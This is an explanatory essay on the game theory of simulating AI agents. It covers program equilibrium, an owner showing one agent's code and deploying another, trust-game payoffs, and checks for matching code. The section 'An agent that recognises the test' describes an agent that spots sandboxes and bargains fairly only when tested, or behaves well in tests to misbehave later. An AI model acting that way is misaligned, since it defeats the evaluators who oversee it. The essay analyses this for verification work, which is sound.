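# Verifying that a simulated AI agent is the agent actually deployed

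## What does it mean for the simulated agent and the deployed agent to be the same?

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions on someone's behalf, for instance by bidding in an auction, negotiating a contract or managing savings. Unlike a human negotiator, it can be copied and run beforehand by the other side to see what it does. Suppose a supplier and a buyer want their agents to settle a price. The supplier hands over its agent's code, the buyer's engineers run it a few hundred times, and it proposes an even split of the gains every time. The buyer agrees to go ahead, but the supplier then connects a different program, one that takes everything it can get. The buyer's simulation correctly predicted what the first program would do, but the supplier never used that program in the negotiation.

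The *shown code* is the program, including any weights and settings, that an owner hands over to be read or simulated. The *deployed agent* is the program, weights, settings and stored memory that determine the action in the real interaction. The two *match* when they are the same in every respect that affects the action. *Substitution* means deploying something other than the shown code, whether the owner showed false code from the start or changed the agent later. In the example, the buyer is the *simulator* and the supplier is the *simulated player*.

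### Programs that play games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

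Howard asked what happens when programs play in place of people and each program receives its opponent's full text as data. He credited the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (integers that encode a whole program) on their foreheads. Howard's program, MIRROR, cooperates if its opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a hypothetical tournament of five MIRRORs and five unconditional defectors, where each player meets every other once, a defector scores 9 points. A MIRROR scores 13, with two from each of the other four MIRRORs and one from each defector. A program can recognise itself because it can contain its own text twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data to compare with its opponent's text. Howard printed an example in 37 lines of BASIC. Just before publication, he learned that R. P. McAfee had independently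 reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) named and generalized the idea. The players are the programs' owners, and each owner's move is to choose a program. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no owner gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of "cooperate if the other program equals mine, otherwise defect" form a program equilibrium because an owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1 instead of 2. More generally, Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player at least as well off as the worst the others could force on them. The copy-checking program is now called CliqueBot, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) still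 uses it as the first example of cooperation in equilibrium.

### Where the models assume the match

In Tennenholtz's setting, the programs run on a shared computer. Each owner submits one file, which the computer executes and also lets the other programs read. Tennenholtz took this idea from John von Neumann, who had observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file like any other. Since there is only one file, the program that the others read is the program that runs. An owner who wants to defect has to submit a defecting program, and the opponent's program will read it.

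The notation of Duclaux and colleagues makes the assumption easy to see. Let run(A | B) stand for the action that program A takes after reading program B. When A plays B, the outcome is the pair

run(A | B), run(B | A).

B occurs twice, once as the text that A reads and once as the program that acts. The supplier's trick needs four programs where this formula has two: the shown programs A and B, and the deployed programs A′ and B′. The outcome is then

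run(A′ | B), run(B′ | A),

and the classical theory covers only the special case in which A′ = A and B′ = B.

Without that condition, the cooperative equilibrium disappears. If both owners show MIRROR but one deploys an unconditional defector, the other owner's MIRROR reads a copy of itself, cooperates and gets 0. The substituting owner gets 3 instead of the 2 it would have got by deploying MIRROR. In the second formula, the other side's action depends only on A′ and B, not on B′, so deploying a defector earns the extra point whatever program an owner shows. If substitution has no downside for the owner and nobody can detect it, the owners are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

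Later papers state the assumption in different ways. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents agents as Python functions, each with a text field called "source", and stipulates that this field holds a valid copy of the agent's code. Python does not enforce this. One line of code would attach the text of the paper's CooperateBot, which always cooperates, to its DefectBot, which never does, and the function that computes outcomes would then pass the false text to the opponent while running DefectBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) starts from algorithms that can read one another's source code. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which gives computer-verified theorems about how nine such programs play against each other, also assumes full mutual transparency. Such a theorem proves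 what two given programs do when they meet, but not that their owners actually run those programs.

Duclaux and colleagues relax full transparency because, in practice, one can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights. Their programs receive only a belief about the opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. But the submitted program still determines this belief, through a fixed rule that the game's designer controls. The belief may be vague, but the owner can influence it only by choosing which program to submit. Their game therefore also doesn't cover a supplier who chooses what to show independently of what to run.

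Biologists have speculated about a gene that gives its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards others with the label. A mutant with the beard but not the altruism would exploit the rest. Howard noted that the programs in his model are immune to such mutants because their label is the gene itself. That immunity is lost when an owner hands over code separately from the agent that will act, because the agent may not run that code.

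The same worry predates programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry discusses players who can see each other's intentions, and asks why either should expect the other to carry out an intention when the other would do better to ignore it. The entry's answer is that conditional strategies are more convincing as algorithms that define a kind of player than as intentions that a player forms. That is a good answer for the program that runs, but code that is shown and might not run has much the same standing as a declared intention.

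In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) turned from mutual reading to the one-sided case of the buyer and the supplier. One player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do in the actual game, as a client might before she trusts a company's AI with her savings. Among the paper's limitations, they list the problem of ensuring that the simulated agent is the one the player ends up interacting with, since the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. They give this point one sentence and propose no remedy. That is reasonable in a paper about equilibria, but anyone who wants to apply the results to a real company's agent needs a remedy.

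### What belongs to the agent

It is obvious what to compare in a program of 37 lines, but a language-model agent has more parts, and some are easy to overlook. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest viewing a large language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling parameters. The architecture is the layout of the network, and the weights are the numbers set by training. The initial prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. Sampling parameters, such as the temperature, control how randomly the model chooses each next piece of text.

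Their list ends in "etc.", and for an agent that acts in the world it should include at least two more items. The first is the agent's tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, or access to a payment system. An agent that can look up the market price will bargain differently from one that has to guess it. The second is the agent's memory, which is whatever it has stored from earlier interactions and consults in the present one. Howard had already argued in 1988 that any stored data a program uses is part of the program, so a player who begins to remember past opponents becomes a player of a different type.

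A difference in any one of these can make the simulated agent differ from the deployed one. The same weights can produce a generous negotiator under one prompt and a hard one under another, so an owner who shares the weights but keeps the prompt private has not shown others the agent that is deployed. A mismatch can also arise by accident, even when researchers want the two to match and have unusually good access to both. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce how a coding agent behaves in real use. A second language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools, and could be given the codebase as it stood at the relevant moment, including untracked files. Another model then saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The researchers suspected that the main source of error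 was their sampling pipeline, which differed from the one in production, and they have since addressed this.

### Same files, same policy, same action

Two agents can be the same in a stricter or a looser sense, and different uses of a simulation call for different senses.

*Same files* is the strictest standard. It requires every part of one agent to match the corresponding part of the other, character for character. MIRROR uses this standard, and Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line therefore produces a new type, which recognises its own copies and defects against the original. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls equilibria of this kind very brittle. Howard also sketched a milder test, in which a program compares only the subroutine that its opponent would use for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

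*Same policy* means that the two agents would choose each action with the same probability in every situation they might meet, even if their files differ. Cooper and colleagues favour programs that work by running their opponents, partly because such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike. A match, as defined above, requires sameness only at this level, since changing a comment or renaming a variable affects no action. Sameness of policy is hard to verify because nobody can observe a whole policy. A buyer who runs the shown code 300 times learns how it behaved in those 300 situations, but two programs can agree in all of them and differ in the next.

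*Same action on this occasion* is narrower still, and may be all the simulator cares about in a single deal. Two agents with the same policy can still act differently. Suppose the supplier's agent cooperates with probability 0.9 and otherwise defects. If the buyer simulates it once and sees it cooperate, the deployed agent, though an exact copy, still has a 10% chance of defecting because it makes its own random draw. To predict the action, the simulator must also know the outcome of that draw, for example by having the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its apparently random choices. Kovařík and colleagues assume in their 2023 model that simulation reveals the precise action, including the result of any randomisation. They acknowledge that whether this assumption makes sense depends on the setting, and expect most of their results to hold without it.

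The strictest sense of sameness, identical files, is often the easiest to check in practice, because a computer can compare two files without analyzing what they do. Identical files show that the two agents have the same policy if the comparison covers every part that affects their actions, including the prompt and memory, but they prove little if it leaves a part out.

### How a match fails

The supplier in the opening example never intended to use the code it showed. That code was *false at submission*, and a buyer able to look at the supplier's live system that day would have noticed the mismatch.

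An owner can also share the genuine agent and replace it later. An inspection on the day of sharing finds nothing wrong, and its result then goes out of date without any sign. The owner need not have acted in bad faith at any point. An owner who rewrites a prompt to fix an unrelated fault has still substituted a different agent if the new prompt changes how the agent bargains.

The shown code may also run unaltered on the agreed day without determining the action. The owner can let the program compute "cooperate", discard the answer and send "defect". The code is then *genuine but not in control of the action*. Tennenholtz's paper notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to execute the strategies they select. This does no harm in his model, which assumes that the selected strategies are carried out, but an owner who controls the connection to the outside world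 can send a different action.

### An agent that recognises the test

A simulation can mislead even when the simulated and deployed agents are identical. Suppose the supplier's negotiating agent looks for signs that it is in a sandbox, such as a price feed that has not moved for a week, and proposes an even split only when it finds them. The supplier shows the buyer this agent in simulation and then deploys the same one. The files are the same and so is the policy, because "bargain fairly in sandboxes and ruthlessly elsewhere" is a single policy that produces different behavior in different situations. The buyer might find the rule by reading the code of a short program, but a neural network may have no single line that contains it.

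Kovařík and colleagues list this problem separately from fake or altered code. Their approach needs simulated agents that cannot tell simulation from reality, and they expect this to become harder to achieve as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable. Their 2024 paper divides the objection in two. The first version is that an indistinguishable simulation is impossible in principle, perhaps because an agent could know that it is conscious and that a simulation could not be. The second is that it is unattainable in practice, because a sufficiently capable agent could always pick an experiment at random and learn from the result whether it is in a simulation. The practical version seems much more pressing for anyone who builds sandboxes.

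*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) presents a formal model of such testing, in which the simulator deploys the agent only if it behaved as intended in simulation. In the model, a decision in the simulation and the corresponding decision in reality are the same decision from the agent's point of view. An agent that would misbehave in reality therefore risks misbehaving in the test too and never being deployed. Even so, an agent that faces several kinds of task may behave well on one kind, in both simulation and reality, because it hopes to misbehave on another after deployment.

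These two problems need different remedies. If the supplier's agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the simulator needs a more convincing sandbox and a wider range of situations. Comparing files would not detect the problem, because the tested and deployed files are identical. But even the most convincing sandbox does not help if the supplier connects a different program after the test.

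## What does the possibility of fake code do to cooperation?

The harm that substitution does depends on what the simulation was achieving in the first place. Kovařík and colleagues work this out in a small game about trust. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and she is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If both sides cooperate, the assistant makes a profit of $50,000, which they split evenly. But Bobble could instead instruct the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk out, in which case neither side gains or loses anything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

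| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot simulate the assistant, she walks out. As long as she might trust, Bobble does better by defecting, because when she trusts, it gets 150 from defecting and only 25 from cooperating. If Bobble defects with probability q, Alice's expected payoff from trusting is 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q, which is negative when q exceeds 1/5. She expects Bobble to defect more often than that, so she doesn't trust it and both get 0.

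### A simulation that costs 7

Now Bobble shares the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer 7 to run it in a sandbox to see whether it cooperates. We assume for the moment that the deployed assistant is certain to run this same code. Alice can walk out, trust the assistant without simulating it, or simulate it and trust it only if it cooperates in the sandbox.

In equilibrium, Alice and Bobble both randomise, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. If Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, they would get 18 and 25, but this is not an equilibrium. Alice would gain 7 by trusting blindly instead of simulating, and once she trusted blindly, Bobble would do better to defect.

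Bobble's defection rate has to make simulating and trusting blindly equally good for Alice:

- Simulating is worth 25(1 − q) − 7.
- Trusting blindly is worth 25(1 − q) − 100q.

These are equal when 100q = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice's simulation rate, s, has to make cooperating and defecting equally good for Bobble. Bobble earns 25 if it cooperates, whether or not Alice simulates it. If it defects, it earns 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, for an average of 150(1 − s). This equals 25 when s = 5/6. Alice's expected payoff is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Bobble robs Alice in 7% × 1/6 of cases, or a little over 1%.

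Walking out also remains an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, even simulating isn't worth 7 to her, and she leaves. Simulation therefore makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general version for games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. Given a technical condition about ties, sufficiently cheap simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before.

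### When Bobble can swap the code

Suppose Bobble can deploy a different program from the one it shows, for free and without Alice being able to detect it. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice can respond only to the shown code, so Bobble never loses by deploying a defector and gains 125 whenever Alice trusts. Bobble will show a cooperative program, because if Alice simulates the shown program, she will not trust any other kind.

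Alice can work this out too. She would see a cooperative assistant in the sandbox whether Bobble was honest or not, so she learns nothing from it about what Bobble will deploy. If she paid for the simulation and trusted the result, she would end up with −107. No equilibrium includes any trust, because Bobble would be certain to defect if Alice trusted, so both players again get 0.

Bobble also loses. It earned 25 on average when the code it showed was certain to run, and now it earns nothing, even if it was willing to deploy that code. An honest company therefore has its own reason to want Alice to be able to verify that the deployed program matches the one it showed her.

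The possibility of fake code does not prevent cooperation in every game. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which Alice and Bob want to meet at the same café in Paris. If Bob shows Alice an agent that heads for a particular café, he has no reason to deploy one that goes elsewhere, because the switch would hurt him as much as her. Alice can therefore rely on the code she is shown without a guarantee that Bob will deploy it.

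Substitution could even help in another of their examples. One player proposes a joint startup that would earn each of them 100. If the other accepts, she protects the profits with a four-letter password. The proposer can try to guess it, gaining another 100 if he is right and going to jail if he is wrong. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try, and the two cooperate. But if he can cheaply simulate her choice of password, she will foresee the theft and refuse to join. If she could secretly change the password after he had simulated her, the theft would fail and the startup could go ahead. Free and undetectable substitution makes simulation uninformative in any game where the simulated player has a motive to mislead, which removes both the harm and the benefit of simulation.

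### How reliable does a check have to be?

In practice, Alice may be able to check whether the deployed agent matches the code she was shown, but the check may be expensive or miss some substitutions. The three calculations below, which do not come from Kovařík and colleagues, extend the trust game to include such checks.

**Deterring Bobble.** Suppose Alice always simulates the shown code and always checks the match. The check catches a substitution with probability d and never raises a false alarm. When it catches one, Alice walks out and Bobble loses F, which might be a fine, a deposit or the value of its reputation. Honesty earns Bobble 25. Showing a cooperative program and deploying a defector earns

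150(1 − d) − dF.

Honesty is at least as good when d ≥ 125/(150 + F).

| Penalty F (thousands of dollars) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5/6, or about 83% |
| 50 | 62.5% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 350 | 25% |
| 1,100 | 10% |

With no penalty, the threshold is 5/6, the same as Alice's simulation rate in the original game, because in both cases defection has to fail five times in six before Bobble does as well by being honest. A perfect check that Alice uses five times in six deters Bobble as much as a check that she always uses but that works five times in six. If her check works 90% of the time, she has to use it in at least 93% of her dealings. If it works less than 5/6 of the time, even checking every time is not enough, and the only equilibrium outcome is again that Alice walks out.

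A large penalty can make up for a weak check, as in the table, only if someone can collect it, which is hard if the agent's owner is anonymous or has no assets. A large penalty also increases what an honest owner loses from a false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 1,100 and the check wrongly flags an honest Bobble 2% of the time. Bobble's honest payoff is then 25 × 0.98 − 1,100 × 0.02 = 2.5, whereas cheating against a 10% detection rate still earns it 25. Cheating is the better choice, although a 10% detection rate was enough when there were no false alarms. Raising the penalty to 1,400 would make honesty better than cheating again, but an honest Bobble would lose money on average and would do better not to offer the assistant.

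**Reassuring Alice.** Now consider Alice's position after the check has found nothing wrong. She should trust only if the remaining chance that Bobble has deployed a defector is at most 1/5, for the reason given at the start. If she put the chance of substitution at p before the check, Bayes' rule puts it afterwards at

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

With p = 1/2, this falls to 1/5 when d = 3/4, so the check has to catch at least three in four substitutions. If she initially suspected nine companies in ten, it would have to catch about 97%. If she initially suspected one in five or fewer, she could trust without any check.

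A detection rate of 3/4 would satisfy Alice if she thinks substitution is as likely as not, but it would not deter Bobble. Without a penalty, cheating would earn Bobble 150 × 1/4 = 37.5, which is more than 25. If Alice started to trust every company that passed, companies in Bobble's position would all have a reason to cheat, and her estimate of 1/2 would soon be far too low. Her calculation is sound for mismatches that don't depend on incentives, such as a technician accidentally loading the wrong version. She needs a detection rate of 5/6 or a penalty to deter deliberate substitution. At a detection rate of 3/4, a penalty of about 17 is enough.

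**Paying for the check.** A simulation without a match check describes a program that may never run. A match check without a simulation shows that a particular program will run, but not what it will do. Suppose Alice can buy a simulation and a perfect match check together for a total cost of k. This is the original game with k in place of 7. Bobble defects with probability k/100, and Alice gets

25(1 − k/100) − k = 25 − 1.25k.

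Alice's gain reaches zero when the two checks together cost k = 20. Above that, she walks out, even though both checks work perfectly. If the simulation alone costs 7, the match check can cost at most 13. If the match check costs 5, the total is 12, Bobble defects 12% of the time, and Alice's payoff falls from 16.25 to 10.

Alice checks 5/6 of the time at any price below 20, because her checking rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. A lower price instead makes Bobble defect less. Bobble gets 25 on average at any such price, so it would like the price to stay below 20 but gains nothing from pushing it lower. It could offer to pay part of the cost, but Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that if the simulated player subsidises the analysis, the simulator will be tempted to put less effort into it and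 keep some of the money.

### Does slight doubt destroy commitment?

These calculations treat doubt as a matter of degree, but some economists have argued that even a tiny amount could prevent cooperation. They considered games in which a leader acts first and a follower sees the leader's choice before responding. A leader often benefits from committing to an action that would be a mistake if both players acted at once. Bobble would be such a leader if Alice could always see for free which program it had deployed.

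Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the leader's advantage disappears if there is even slight noise in what the follower observes. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the example that Bagwell used. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
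| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both move at once, the leader plays C, which earns one point more than S whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also C, so they get 4 each. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the follower will copy it, since copying is the best reply to either move. The leader therefore plays S, which now earns 5, while C would earn 4.

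Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong move with a small probability ε, and that the leader plays S for certain. In equilibrium the follower already knows that the leader plays S, so if she sees C, she concludes that it was an error and plays S anyway. But if she always plays S, the leader can get 6 by switching to C. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain, however small ε is. It is an equilibrium for both to always play C, because a follower who expects C ignores her signal, and the leader would get only 3 by switching to S. Similarly, in the trust game, if Alice were completely sure that Bobble was honest, she would dismiss any alarm as false, so the alarm would not deter cheating.

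Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only equilibria in which neither side randomises. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that his game always also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that is close to full commitment when the noise is small. In this equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε. The follower may see C because the leader played S and the signal was wrong, or because the leader played C and the signal was right. Both cases have probability ε(1 − ε), so after seeing C she thinks S and C are equally likely. Either reply then earns her 2.5 on average, so she is willing to randomise.

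She also has to keep the leader indifferent. Let r be the probability that she plays C after seeing C. (After seeing S, she always plays S.) The leader's payoffs are

- 5 − 2εr from playing S, and
- 6 − 2(1 − ε)r from playing C.

They are equal when r = 1/(2 − 4ε). If the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the leader plays S 99% of the time, the follower acts on a C signal about 51% of the time, and the leader gets about 4.99 instead of 5. Since r can't exceed 1, this equilibrium exists only if the signal is right at least 3/4 of the time. Turocy finds the same threshold by computing the equilibria at each level of accuracy. At exactly 3/4, the leader still gets 4.5 in this equilibrium, but with a less accurate signal, the only remaining outcome is the one where the leader gets 4. In a third equilibrium, the leader nearly always plays C.

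The same method applies to Alice and Bobble. Suppose Alice gets a free signal of what the deployed agent will do that is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. In the mixed equilibrium, Bobble defects only about 0.25% of the time, and both players get between 24.6 and 24.8. This equilibrium no longer exists if the signal is wrong more than 1/7 of the time. Small random errors therefore do little harm here, provided the players reach this equilibrium and not the one in which Alice walks out.

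This reply to Bagwell does not help when the owner controls what the other side sees. In his model, the signal is wrong at random, so it is still evidence of what the leader did. When Bobble can show any program, the signal no longer depends on what it deploys. The signal is then as uninformative as one that is right half the time, which is well below the threshold in either game. A match check helps by making the evidence depend on the deployed agent again.

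### Which equilibrium do people reach?

Both the commitment equilibrium and the no-commitment equilibrium remain equilibria when signals are slightly noisy, so theory alone does not settle which to expect. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 120 economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure and slightly different payoffs. They compared signals that were wrong 0%, 1% and 10% of the time. Each condition had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy conditions, each leader hid a decision inside an envelope, and a draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips determined whether the signal written on the outside was correct.

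With 1% noise, the number of leaders who chose S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it started at 15 and ended at 14, which Huck and Müller put down mainly to boredom. The first round with 10% noise looked somewhat like Bagwell's prediction, but experience moved people towards commitment. This is good evidence against the view that slight noise makes commitment useless in practice. However, the sample was small, and the players knew exactly how often the signals would be wrong, which a client worried about fake code usually doesn't know.

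Models of learning are less favourable to commitment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) compared several processes by which populations of players might adjust their strategies. Only one led uniquely to commitment, and in that process players continuously move towards the best reply to what everyone else is currently doing. For a broad class of processes based on imitation or short-sighted best replies, with occasional random experiments, no commitment is the long-run outcome if the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level. With 1% noise, this means more than 100 players. This happens because each player in the no-commitment equilibrium strictly loses by changing strategy, whereas players in the mixed equilibrium are indifferent and can easily drift away.

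The mixed-strategy reply also depends on the kind of game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended it to games with many leaders and followers. They found that, except for special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game is always close to an equilibrium outcome with small noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, showed that this fails in an economically natural setting where the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price. In that setting, no mixed equilibrium with noisy observation comes close to the outcome with perfect observation, because mixed equilibria need a leader who is exactly indifferent, and the supplier can break that indifference with a small price cut.

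The cost of observing can have a similar effect to noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including competition between firms that choose quantities or prices, if observing the leader costs even a little, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe the leader. Alice's game is an exception, since she pays 7 to simulate and both sides still gain. Part of the explanation may be that a firm can adjust its quantity by small amounts, whereas Bobble's assistant either robs her or doesn't. If agents can also adjust their behaviour by small amounts, Alice's simulation becomes much less useful, as the final case in this section shows.

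### Hidden contracts and visible intentions

Economists studied a version of the fake-code problem before anyone negotiated through software. A company can commit itself to tough behaviour by hiring a manager whose contract rewards it. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *strategic delegation*, describe the standard objection, due to Katz, that this cannot work if rivals do not see the contract. The company could announce a tough contract and privately sign a soft one, just as an owner could show one program and deploy another.

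Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, replied that hidden delegation can still be a useful commitment, even when the players could have played the game themselves. They analysed an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 100 and the responder is expected to send an agent that refuses anything below 60. The proposer offers 60, and the agent accepts. The responder would gain nothing by secretly sending a softer agent, because it would accept the same 60. In the trust game, by contrast, Bobble gains 125 from a secret substitution exactly when Alice trusts it.

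So hidden code is a more serious problem when the owner would want to break the promise after the other side has relied on it than when the promise is a threat that the agent never has to carry out. Even with such a threat, the proposer may doubt that the tough agent exists, and may test it with an offer of 10. Fershtman and Kalai found that the benefit of hidden delegation depends on whether the game can be repeated, the probability that others observe the delegation, and whether the owner gives the agent incentives or instructions. A fixed program is more like an agent with instructions.

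Conversely, a secret change may not be entirely secret. Standard game theory assumes that when one player changes strategy, the others carry on as before. Halpern and Pass (2013) drop this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. Their players believe that a decision to switch may leak out and change what others do, as when someone who plans to defect looks guilty. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as a setting in which each player always runs a free but unreliable simulation of the other.

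Halpern and Pass show that rational play between translucent players rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation can earn as much as 2 and defection as little as 1, so cooperation survives, although ordinary game theory rules it out immediately.

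For Bobble, translucency works like a match check. An employee might report a substitution, or another customer might notice it. If Bobble believes that news of a switch will reach Alice in time with probability d, the calculation is the same as before. With no penalty, d must be at least 5/6 for Bobble to prefer honesty. A leak and a formal check can together reach that threshold when neither does alone. For example, a check that catches 60% of substitutions and an independent 60% chance of a leak would together expose 84%, just above 5/6. But deterrence depends on Bobble's own estimate of the chance of a leak, and a small company with loyal staff may believe that nothing will leak.

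### An agent whose random choices cannot be predicted

Everything so far assumes that simulating the deployed agent's program reveals exactly what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2024 paper, where the simulator learns the probabilities with which the agent acts but not the outcome of the random draw. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, Alice would learn nothing useful by simulating an agent that picks each move with probability 1/3, but she would win every time if she could predict its actual draw.

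Their trust game has slightly different payoffs, again in thousands of dollars. Cooperation pays Alice and Bob 20 each, and if Bob's robot defects, it takes 100 from her and gives it to him. Simulation costs 2. Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after seeing the simulation, because trusting it still has a positive expected payoff. The same reasoning applies to 98%, and so on. If the robot cooperates with probability x, trusting it is worth

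20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100.

At x = 85%, this is 2, just enough to repay the cost of simulation. But once Alice has simulated, she has already spent the 2 and will trust any robot that gives her a positive expected payoff. Bob can therefore lower x to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where she gains nothing from trusting and cannot recover the cost of simulation. So she never simulates, and the only equilibrium is again the one in which she walks out.

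This happens even though Bob deploys the same 83.3% robot he shows, so comparing the files would find nothing wrong. Kovařík and colleagues prove that such simulation cannot help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting. Bob could remedy this by committing to the source of the random draw as well as to the program, in a form that Alice can use in her simulation. She would then predict the action itself, as in the 2023 model.

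Another remedy is to give Alice a safer alternative to full trust. In the 2024 paper, she can also trust the robot partially, by using a more secure bank that costs more in tax. This pays 10 each if the robot cooperates, and if it defects, she loses only 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot cannot tell how far she trusts it. Full trust is better for her than partial trust only if

20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

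which means that x must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes below this, Alice switches to partial trust, and he loses more than he gains. He therefore stops shading at 88.2%, where full trust is worth about 5.9 to her, and she can afford the simulation.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating. At a simulation cost of 2, the payoffs imply that Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time, and that Alice makes about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Reliable cooperation would bring them 20 each, but both still do better than if Alice had walked out.

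Unpredictable randomness can also help when cooperation depends on privacy. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some such games, learning only the agent's probabilities is better for the players overall than learning its exact action. In the startup example, a simulation that revealed only that every password was equally likely would not help the proposer steal, so the other player could safely join.

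## How can the code that is shown differ from the code that runs?

In the trust game, Bobble deceived Alice crudely, by showing one program and running another. An owner can also mislead a simulator, sometimes unintentionally, with code that is largely or even entirely genuine. In each case below, the code already misrepresents the agent when the owner hands it over.

### A wholly different program

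If the supplier shows the buyer one program and deploys an unrelated one, the buyer learns from the simulation only what the supplier wants it to believe. The most direct check would be to compare the file the buyer received with the file on the supplier's live machine, but the supplier controls that machine and the buyer can rarely inspect it.

The buyer can still watch what the deployed agent does. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 and the shown program can never produce a demand above 50. If the deployed agent demands 70, the buyer knows that a different program made the demand and can refuse the deal. If the shown program produces a demand for 70 in one deal out of twenty, a single such demand doesn't prove that the programs differ, and the buyer needs a long record of deals to tell. In the trust game, even conclusive evidence comes too late, because Alice sees the assistant's real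 behaviour only after her money is gone.

A buyer who lets the supplier run the simulation is in an even weaker position. Wolf, Palma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trustworthy Distributed Certification of Program Execution* that a customer who commissions software cannot reliably tell whether the developer's tests ran on the customer's version, or ran at all. They propose a system in which other computers re-execute segments of a program's run and certify the results. This would show that a given program produced the reported results, but not that the supplier will deploy that program.

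### A genuine program with a part missing

An owner may hand over the agent's real program but leave out its prompt, weights, tools or settings. The buyer then has to supply the missing part itself, and the error in the buyer's conclusion depends on which part it is.

If the prompt or the tools are missing, the buyer uses its own and learns only how the model bargains with those. If the weights are missing entirely, the buyer will notice, because a neural network cannot run without them. The omission is more dangerous when the code names a well-known public model and the buyer downloads that, unaware that the supplier has trained its own copy further.

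A missing setting is the easiest omission to overlook. Suppose the model gives an even split a probability of 0.6 and a hard offer a probability of 0.4. If the buyer sets the temperature to zero, the program always picks the more likely option, and the buyer sees 300 even splits in 300 runs. If the supplier's temperature is one, the deployed agent follows the model's probabilities and makes the hard offer in about two deals out of five.

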